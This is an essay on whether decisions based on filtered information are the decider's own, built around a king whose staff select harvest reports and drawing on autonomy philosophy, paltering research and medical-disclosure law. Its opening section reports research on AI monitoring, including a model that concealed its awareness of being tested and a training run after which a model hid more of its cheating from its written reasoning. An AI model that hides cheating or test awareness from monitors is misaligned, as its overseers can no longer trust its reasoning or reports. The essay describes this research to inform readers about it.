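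Other tools translate the activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a pattern of activity and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. If the description leaves out too much, the reconstruction is poor. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed researchers were testing it but did not say so.

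People also have to assess such a translation, because it is a second source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description only has to help the other model rebuild the pattern, so it could do that and still mislead a human reader. The researchers therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. They also tested the tool on a deliberately misaligned model, and AI investigators using it did better than those using other methods.

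Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability researchers have shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The researchers find the tools useful but not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

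*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI to answer questions about other AIs in a way that people can justifiably trust. The AI would practise on many tasks with verified answers, which would give it a track record. People would still have to decide how far that record applies to questions whose answers they can't verify.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty made words related to cheating 61% rarer, but the share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

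Suppose the minister's adviser hides an important fact in one recommendation out of 100. A monitor flags 90% of these and also flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, it would flag nine that hide something and about 50 that don't, so a flag would be right only about 15% of the time. Without a flag, the probability of a hidden fact would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. The monitor would be valuable at these invented rates, but the minister would need cases with known answers to measure the real ones. The monitor also can't help if the adviser sincerely but wrongly believes that the rival has no tunnel.

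A flag is most useful when it leads to evidence that people can assess for themselves. If the monitor indicates that the adviser has been considering a tunnel, the minister can have her analysts recheck the satellite photographs for fresh piles of rock. If they find some, she no longer has to trust the monitor or the adviser on that point.

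## A king whose staff choose his reports: is the decision his own?

Philosophers who study personal autonomy, or self-government, ask whether a decision based on someone else's information is the decider's own. Alfred Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that even a person with perfect self-control may lack autonomy. One of his examples is King George, who knows what he values, thinks clearly and does what he decides. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, recounts that George still rules against his deepest commitments because his staff systematically distort the information that reaches him.

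To make the example concrete, suppose the kingdom has ten provinces, and each autumn George decides whether to open the royal granaries. Above all, he wants nobody to starve. This year the harvest failed in three provinces. Here are three versions of what his staff might do:

- **False reports.** The staff sell grain and profit if the granaries stay shut, so they write that all ten harvests were good.
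- **True reports, selected for the staff's benefit.** The same staff send accurate accounts of the seven good harvests and nothing about the other three. George assumes that the rest of the kingdom did equally well.
- **True reports, selected for George's purposes.** Loyal staff send accounts of the three failed harvests. They leave out the seven good ones because nobody there needs help.

In the first two versions George keeps the granaries shut and people starve. In the third he opens them.

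### Endorsing a decision made in ignorance

One influential group of theories defines autonomy by how people relate to their own motives. Harry Frankfurt held that people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by, and he later extended this account to autonomy. An addict who hates his craving fails this test. George passes it in all three versions because he acts out of concern for his subjects and is glad to do so.

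Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them, but he also required the absence of influences such as coercion and manipulation. He can therefore deny that George is autonomous when his staff lie. But if the staff were honest and a flood had carried off the letters from the three provinces, nobody would have manipulated George, and by Dworkin's definition his decision would apparently be his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about why.

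Michael McKenna goes further and treats George's ignorance as irrelevant to his autonomy. In *The relationship between autonomous and morally responsible agency*, he argues that autonomy requires less knowledge than moral responsibility does. In his main example, Tal gives his sick friend Daphne medicine from a mislabelled bottle and poisons her. McKenna says Tal is not morally responsible for the poisoning but acts autonomously, because he follows his self-chosen principle of always trying to help innocent people who suffer.

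Knutzen replies that this works only because McKenna describes the principle as an attempt. Tal wants to help Daphne, not just to try, and George wants his people to eat. Knutzen also argues that autonomy requires control. Nobody would call a man autonomous if he had admirable principles but no power to act on them. Ignorance also takes away control, so it would be arbitrary to count only the loss of power.

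Another argument supports McKenna's conclusion. Suppose two kings receive the same reports, reason in the same way and give the same order, but hail has ruined the crops in only one of the kingdoms. It seems odd that hail in a distant province could determine whether a king governs himself. On this view, George loses the decision if his staff lie to control it, but not if an honest clerk passes on a mistake.

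This argument is persuasive about George's reasoning, which is equally his own whether or not the crops survived. But he is also trying to achieve something in the world, and he succeeds only if they did. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "his decision" refers to. George made his own choice to keep the granaries shut because he believed everyone had food, but in doing so he left three provinces to starve, which he never chose under that description. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, similarly explains the disagreement by arguing that false beliefs can leave a person's reflection on his motives intact while damaging the understanding that autonomy also requires.

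### Mele's condition on information

Mele concludes that George is "informationally cut-off" from autonomous action. In a passage that Pugh quotes, Mele says a person is cut off in this way if his information leaves him with "no control over the success of his efforts to achieve his end".

Under this condition, true reports can cut George off as completely as false ones, because in the first two versions he believes the same thing, gives the same order and fails for the same reason. The condition also doesn't depend on the staff's motives, and Knutzen accepts the consequence that, other things being equal, an accident can damage autonomy as much as a disinformation campaign. With loyal staff, George isn't cut off, because the reports change when the harvests change and his orders change with them.

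Most decision-makers have some control, and having none is an extreme case. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, doubts that anyone would deny Columbus his autonomy just because his decision to sail west was ill-informed. Knutzen answers that a decision needs some minimum level of understanding to be autonomous at all, and that more relevant information beyond that minimum makes it more autonomous. Columbus could therefore have met the minimum and still have gained autonomy from a better map.

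Pugh proposes a test for which false beliefs undermine a person's autonomy. A false belief doesn't undermine it if there is a nearby possible world, meaning a situation only slightly different from the real one, in which the person has the same beliefs in the relevant circumstances and gets what they want. Sheila, who pours herself a glass of water from the kitchen tap to quench her thirst, not knowing that it is contaminated, fails the test. A patient passes it if she agrees to a treatment believing that a side effect with a chance below 1% won't happen, even if it then does, because in many nearby worlds she holds the same belief and the treatment goes well.

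The difficulty is deciding which circumstances to hold fixed. If a freak hailstorm ruined the three harvests, there is a nearby world in which it missed them and George was right to keep the granaries shut. The test might then imply that his ignorance did his autonomy no harm, although his staff knew about the hail and hid it. It would be better to hold fixed everything that had already happened when he decided. The patient would still pass, because the side effect was in the future. This would reverse Pugh's verdict on a patient whose rare and undetected physiology made the side effect certain, but that seems acceptable, since something she didn't know meant she was bound to fail.

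### Every summary leaves something out

One objection to Mele's condition is that a king needs others to select his information. He could not read the yield of every field, and he would learn little if he tried. If this selection were enough to mean that his decision was not his own, nobody would own a decision that relied on a newspaper, a map or a doctor.

The third version shows that the objection is right about selection itself. The loyal staff leave out seven provinces and the disloyal staff only three, yet George can do what he set out to do only with the loyal staff's reports. So the amount left out is a poor guide to whether the decision is his own.

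George's decision can also be his own even if an omitted fact would have changed his mind. Suppose a foreign merchant was offering grain at half price, and George would have bought it instead of opening the granaries if he had known. His decision to open them was still his own, because almost everyone who makes a choice misses some better option. The missing fact cost him money, but it didn't make his order do the opposite of what he intended.

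Medical law has to draw a similar line, because a doctor can't describe every risk of every treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. Such births carried a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, partly because the chance of serious harm to the baby was small and partly because she thought women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities.

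The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks. In Pugh's summary, a fact is material if it would probably matter to any reasonable person facing the same choice, or if the doctor ought to realise it would matter to this particular patient. British courts had given much more weight to what a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed. The ruling therefore moved the standard for selecting information from the adviser's profession to the person making the decision.

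The three failed harvests are material to George under either part of the test. Any reasonable ruler deciding about the granaries would want to know about them, and his staff know that he cares about hunger more than anything else. The seven good harvests matter much less once he knows where people need food. But the test for what staff should disclose is broader than a test for whether the decision is his own. George might consider the merchant's offer important, so good staff should mention it, even though his decision would still be his own if they forgot.

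Staff also can't satisfy the materiality requirement by burying a fact. Pugh points out that a patient may know a fact without grasping what it means for her own choice. If staff listed the three failures on page 90 of an agricultural survey, they would technically have disclosed them, but George might understand no more than before.

### Misleading with true statements

Psychologists call the disloyal staff's second method paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Todd Rogers and colleagues studied it in *Artful Paltering* (2017). In one of their examples, a buyer asks about next year's sales, which will probably be flat, and the seller truthfully replies that sales have grown consistently for the past ten years. In one pilot study, more than half of the executives on a negotiation course said they had paltered in some or most of their negotiations.

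The experiments found that palterers tended to judge their conduct by the truth of what they had said, while the people they misled judged it by the false impression it left. The misled people thought paltering especially unethical when it answered a direct question. Palterers tended to get better terms than honest negotiators, but they also risked ending without a deal and damaging their reputations. But negotiators expect the other side to be selective, and a king doesn't expect this of his own staff, so George may be easier to mislead and angrier when he finds out.

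The finding about direct questions suggests that George could ask "Did the harvest fail anywhere?" instead of "How was the harvest?" Seven good reports seem to answer the general question, but they would look like an evasion of the specific one. The staff would have to admit the failures, lie or visibly avoid the question.

Philosophers disagree about whether, and why, this kind of influence is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists overstating an option's advantages and understating its disadvantages among a manipulator's possible tactics. The disloyal staff do both without writing a false sentence. In their 2019 work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. George's staff exploit his trust and rely on his not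 knowing that they report only good harvests. If they told him, he would no longer be fooled.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that manipulation gets people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Honest persuasion can do this too, so a theory of manipulation needs a further condition. In earlier work, Noggle added that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulators consider ideal. The disloyal staff do this when they try to make George believe something they know is false.

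Suppose all ten harvests succeed and the disloyal staff report them accurately, because they still want the granaries closed. George's belief is true, his reasoning is sound and his decision is right, so by Noggle's standard the staff haven't caused any fault or tried to. Moti Gorin, however, argues that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons, if those reasons don't guide the manipulators' own conduct. The staff would also have praised the harvest in a famine, so on Gorin's view they may be manipulating George even when they inform him correctly.

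Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulation and deception don't in themselves defeat autonomy. Everybody acts in circumstances they only partly understand, and a deceived person still works out for herself how to respond to the world as she sees it. The manipulator may wrong her in another way, such as by failing to respect her. On this view, George can condemn his staff and still hold that he governed himself. The view explains less well why he would say that leaving the provinces to starve was never what he wanted, once he learned the truth.

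### Loyal staff who could change their minds

By any of these views, the loyal staff aren't manipulating George, but he still depends on them. Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. George's staff could likewise start hiding failed harvests next year. Oberman applied Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination to AI advice. Knutzen, who otherwise thinks the source of ignorance makes no difference to autonomy, allows that the source may matter when it puts one person in another's power.

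Unlike a slave with his master, George can dismiss his staff, but he would first have to notice that something was wrong, as the ministry would with its vendor. Pettit argues that power over someone doesn't dominate them if suitable checks force the holder to respect their interests, so people who rely on a pilot or a doctor aren't necessarily dominated. George would be much less at his staff's mercy if the provinces could petition him directly and judges travelled the kingdom looking for false reports.

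Non-domination is therefore a better test of George's institutions than of this year's order. If his staff are loyal but nothing checks them, his decision to open the granaries can be fully his own, yet he has no assurance that the next one will be.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) raises a related concern about the people a decision affects. Vaassen calls an AI system opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. Suppose an accurate and fair hiring algorithm rejects an applicant because of her weak references, but she never learns the reason. She can't predict that similar employers will also reject her, and she doesn't know that better references would help. Opacity can therefore reduce her ability to shape her own life even if the algorithm makes no mistakes.

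George's subjects could have the same problem even if his staff were loyal. A village that has lost its crop can't seek help effectively if nobody there knows what gets a harvest into the king's reports. Vaassen doesn't require people to understand the whole mechanism. Nobody asks how the brains of a hiring committee's members work, and "your references were unconvincing" is often enough. If the staff announced a rule such as "we report any province that has lost a third of its crop", the villagers would know what evidence to send, and George would know what it means when the staff don't mention a province.

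### Three tests of ownership

There are several ways to decide whether George owns a decision based on selected reports. The table applies three of them.

| Test | False reports | Selected for the staff | Selected for George |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would he change his decision if he learned the rule? | He would at least investigate | Yes | No |
| Does the rule serve his questions? | No | No | Yes |
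| Did he choose the rule, and can he revise it? | No | No | Possibly |

The test of learning the rule shows a difference between lies and selected truths. If George discovers that his staff always write "good harvest", he knows that their letters are worthless but not where people are hungry. But if he discovers that they report only the good harvests, he can infer from their seven reports that the three missing harvests failed, which gives him a complete account. A decider shown only three passes from ten product tests would learn less from the rule, because she would still not know how many of the other seven tests were failures.

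George might change his order out of anger at his staff, so under this test the change should count only if it results from what he learns about the kingdom from the rule. His decision can also pass the test by luck. In the good year, learning the disloyal staff's rule would not change his decision, although the rule would have misled him in a bad one. John Christman's condition avoids this problem because it concerns the process. In Knutzen's summary of this kind of view, an attitude is someone's own if he wouldn't disown it on learning where it came from. George would object to the disloyal staff's rule even in a good year. But a vain king who enjoyed flattering reports and didn't mind where they came from would count as autonomous, however little he knew.

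Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge also passes the test of learning the rule, because she already knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation and convicts anyway. This seems the right result, since each verdict is her own considered response to the evidence. But the prosecutor still determines how many people she convicts, so every decision can be a person's own even if she doesn't control the overall pattern.

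George can reasonably trust the loyal staff because their rule serves him, but they can share his aims and still fail to answer his questions. Suppose they hide one failed harvest because they fear he would panic, empty the granaries and leave nothing for the spring. They want what he wants, and they may even be right about the spring, but they have still made the decision for him. Montgomery's obstetrician did much the same when she left out a risk that might have led her patient to choose a caesarean. Loyal staff should also tell him about important matters he hasn't asked about. If he asks about grain while cattle are dying of disease, they should tell him about the cattle. The relevant questions are those he would ask if he knew what they know, which brings back the idea that an omission matters when it would make his order defeat his own purpose.

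Requiring George to have chosen the rule is too strict a test for a single decision. A new king who inherits loyal staff can make an informed decision in his first week, before he has set any rules. The test can also be too easy to pass, because George may have chosen the rule years ago on his staff's advice. The power to revise the rule matters more, provided he can find out when it needs revising.

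The first test is therefore the best guide to whether this year's decision is George's own, and Christman's question serves as a check against luck. The power to revise the rule matters more for whether his next decision will be his own.

### Is George to blame for not asking?

Even if leaving the provinces to starve wasn't George's own decision, he may be to blame for it. Arpaly warns against assuming that a theory of autonomy settles who is responsible. She discusses David Velleman's example of a man whose unrecognised resentment makes him shout at a friend until they part in anger. Velleman doesn't regard this as fully the man's own action, but most people would still blame the man for it.

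Velleman suggests that the man is to blame for failing to keep watch on his resentment. Arpaly objects that he may not have known beforehand that he had to be careful, or may have had no effective way to do so. Her cases concern anger and temptation, but the same limit applies to ignorance. George can fairly be blamed for not being more vigilant only if he had some reason to check and some way of doing so. Pugh cites a similar idea from Aristotle, who held that ignorance doesn't make an action involuntary if the person is responsible for being ignorant.

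By this standard, George is more to blame when his staff select true reports than when they lie. If they give him ten false letters, one for each of his ten provinces, he has no obvious reason for suspicion. If they give him only seven true ones, he can notice that three provinces are missing, because he knows how many he has. The transport official could not have noticed the missing flooding letters in this way, because she had no list of the subjects her summary should cover.

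Checking would also have cost George little. If he had sent riders to three provinces chosen at random, the probability that at least one would have found a failed harvest is

1 − (7 × 6 × 5) / (10 × 9 × 8) = 0.71.

A king is careless if he won't spare three riders when thousands of lives may depend on it. He would have a much better excuse if the disloyal staff had bribed the riders too. But if he had once ordered his staff never to bring him bad news, he would have almost no excuse, because he would have helped cause his own ignorance.

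George also has a stronger duty to ask than Montgomery had as a patient. The law puts the duty to disclose on the doctor, because patients often don't know enough to ask the right questions, and a patient who fails to ask mostly harms herself. George's subjects suffer for his ignorance, and finding out whether they have food is part of his job. His staff are no less to blame for misleading him, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same death.

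Blame is also separate from the duty to put things right. Suppose George had sent honest riders who, by bad luck, visited three of the provinces with good harvests. He might be blameless, but once he learned the truth he would still have to send food, because he is the one with the granaries.

The king can be at fault even in a year when loyal staff report every failed harvest and nobody starves. If he has no way of noticing when they stop being reliable, he is carelessly risking other people's lives, whether or not anything goes wrong.
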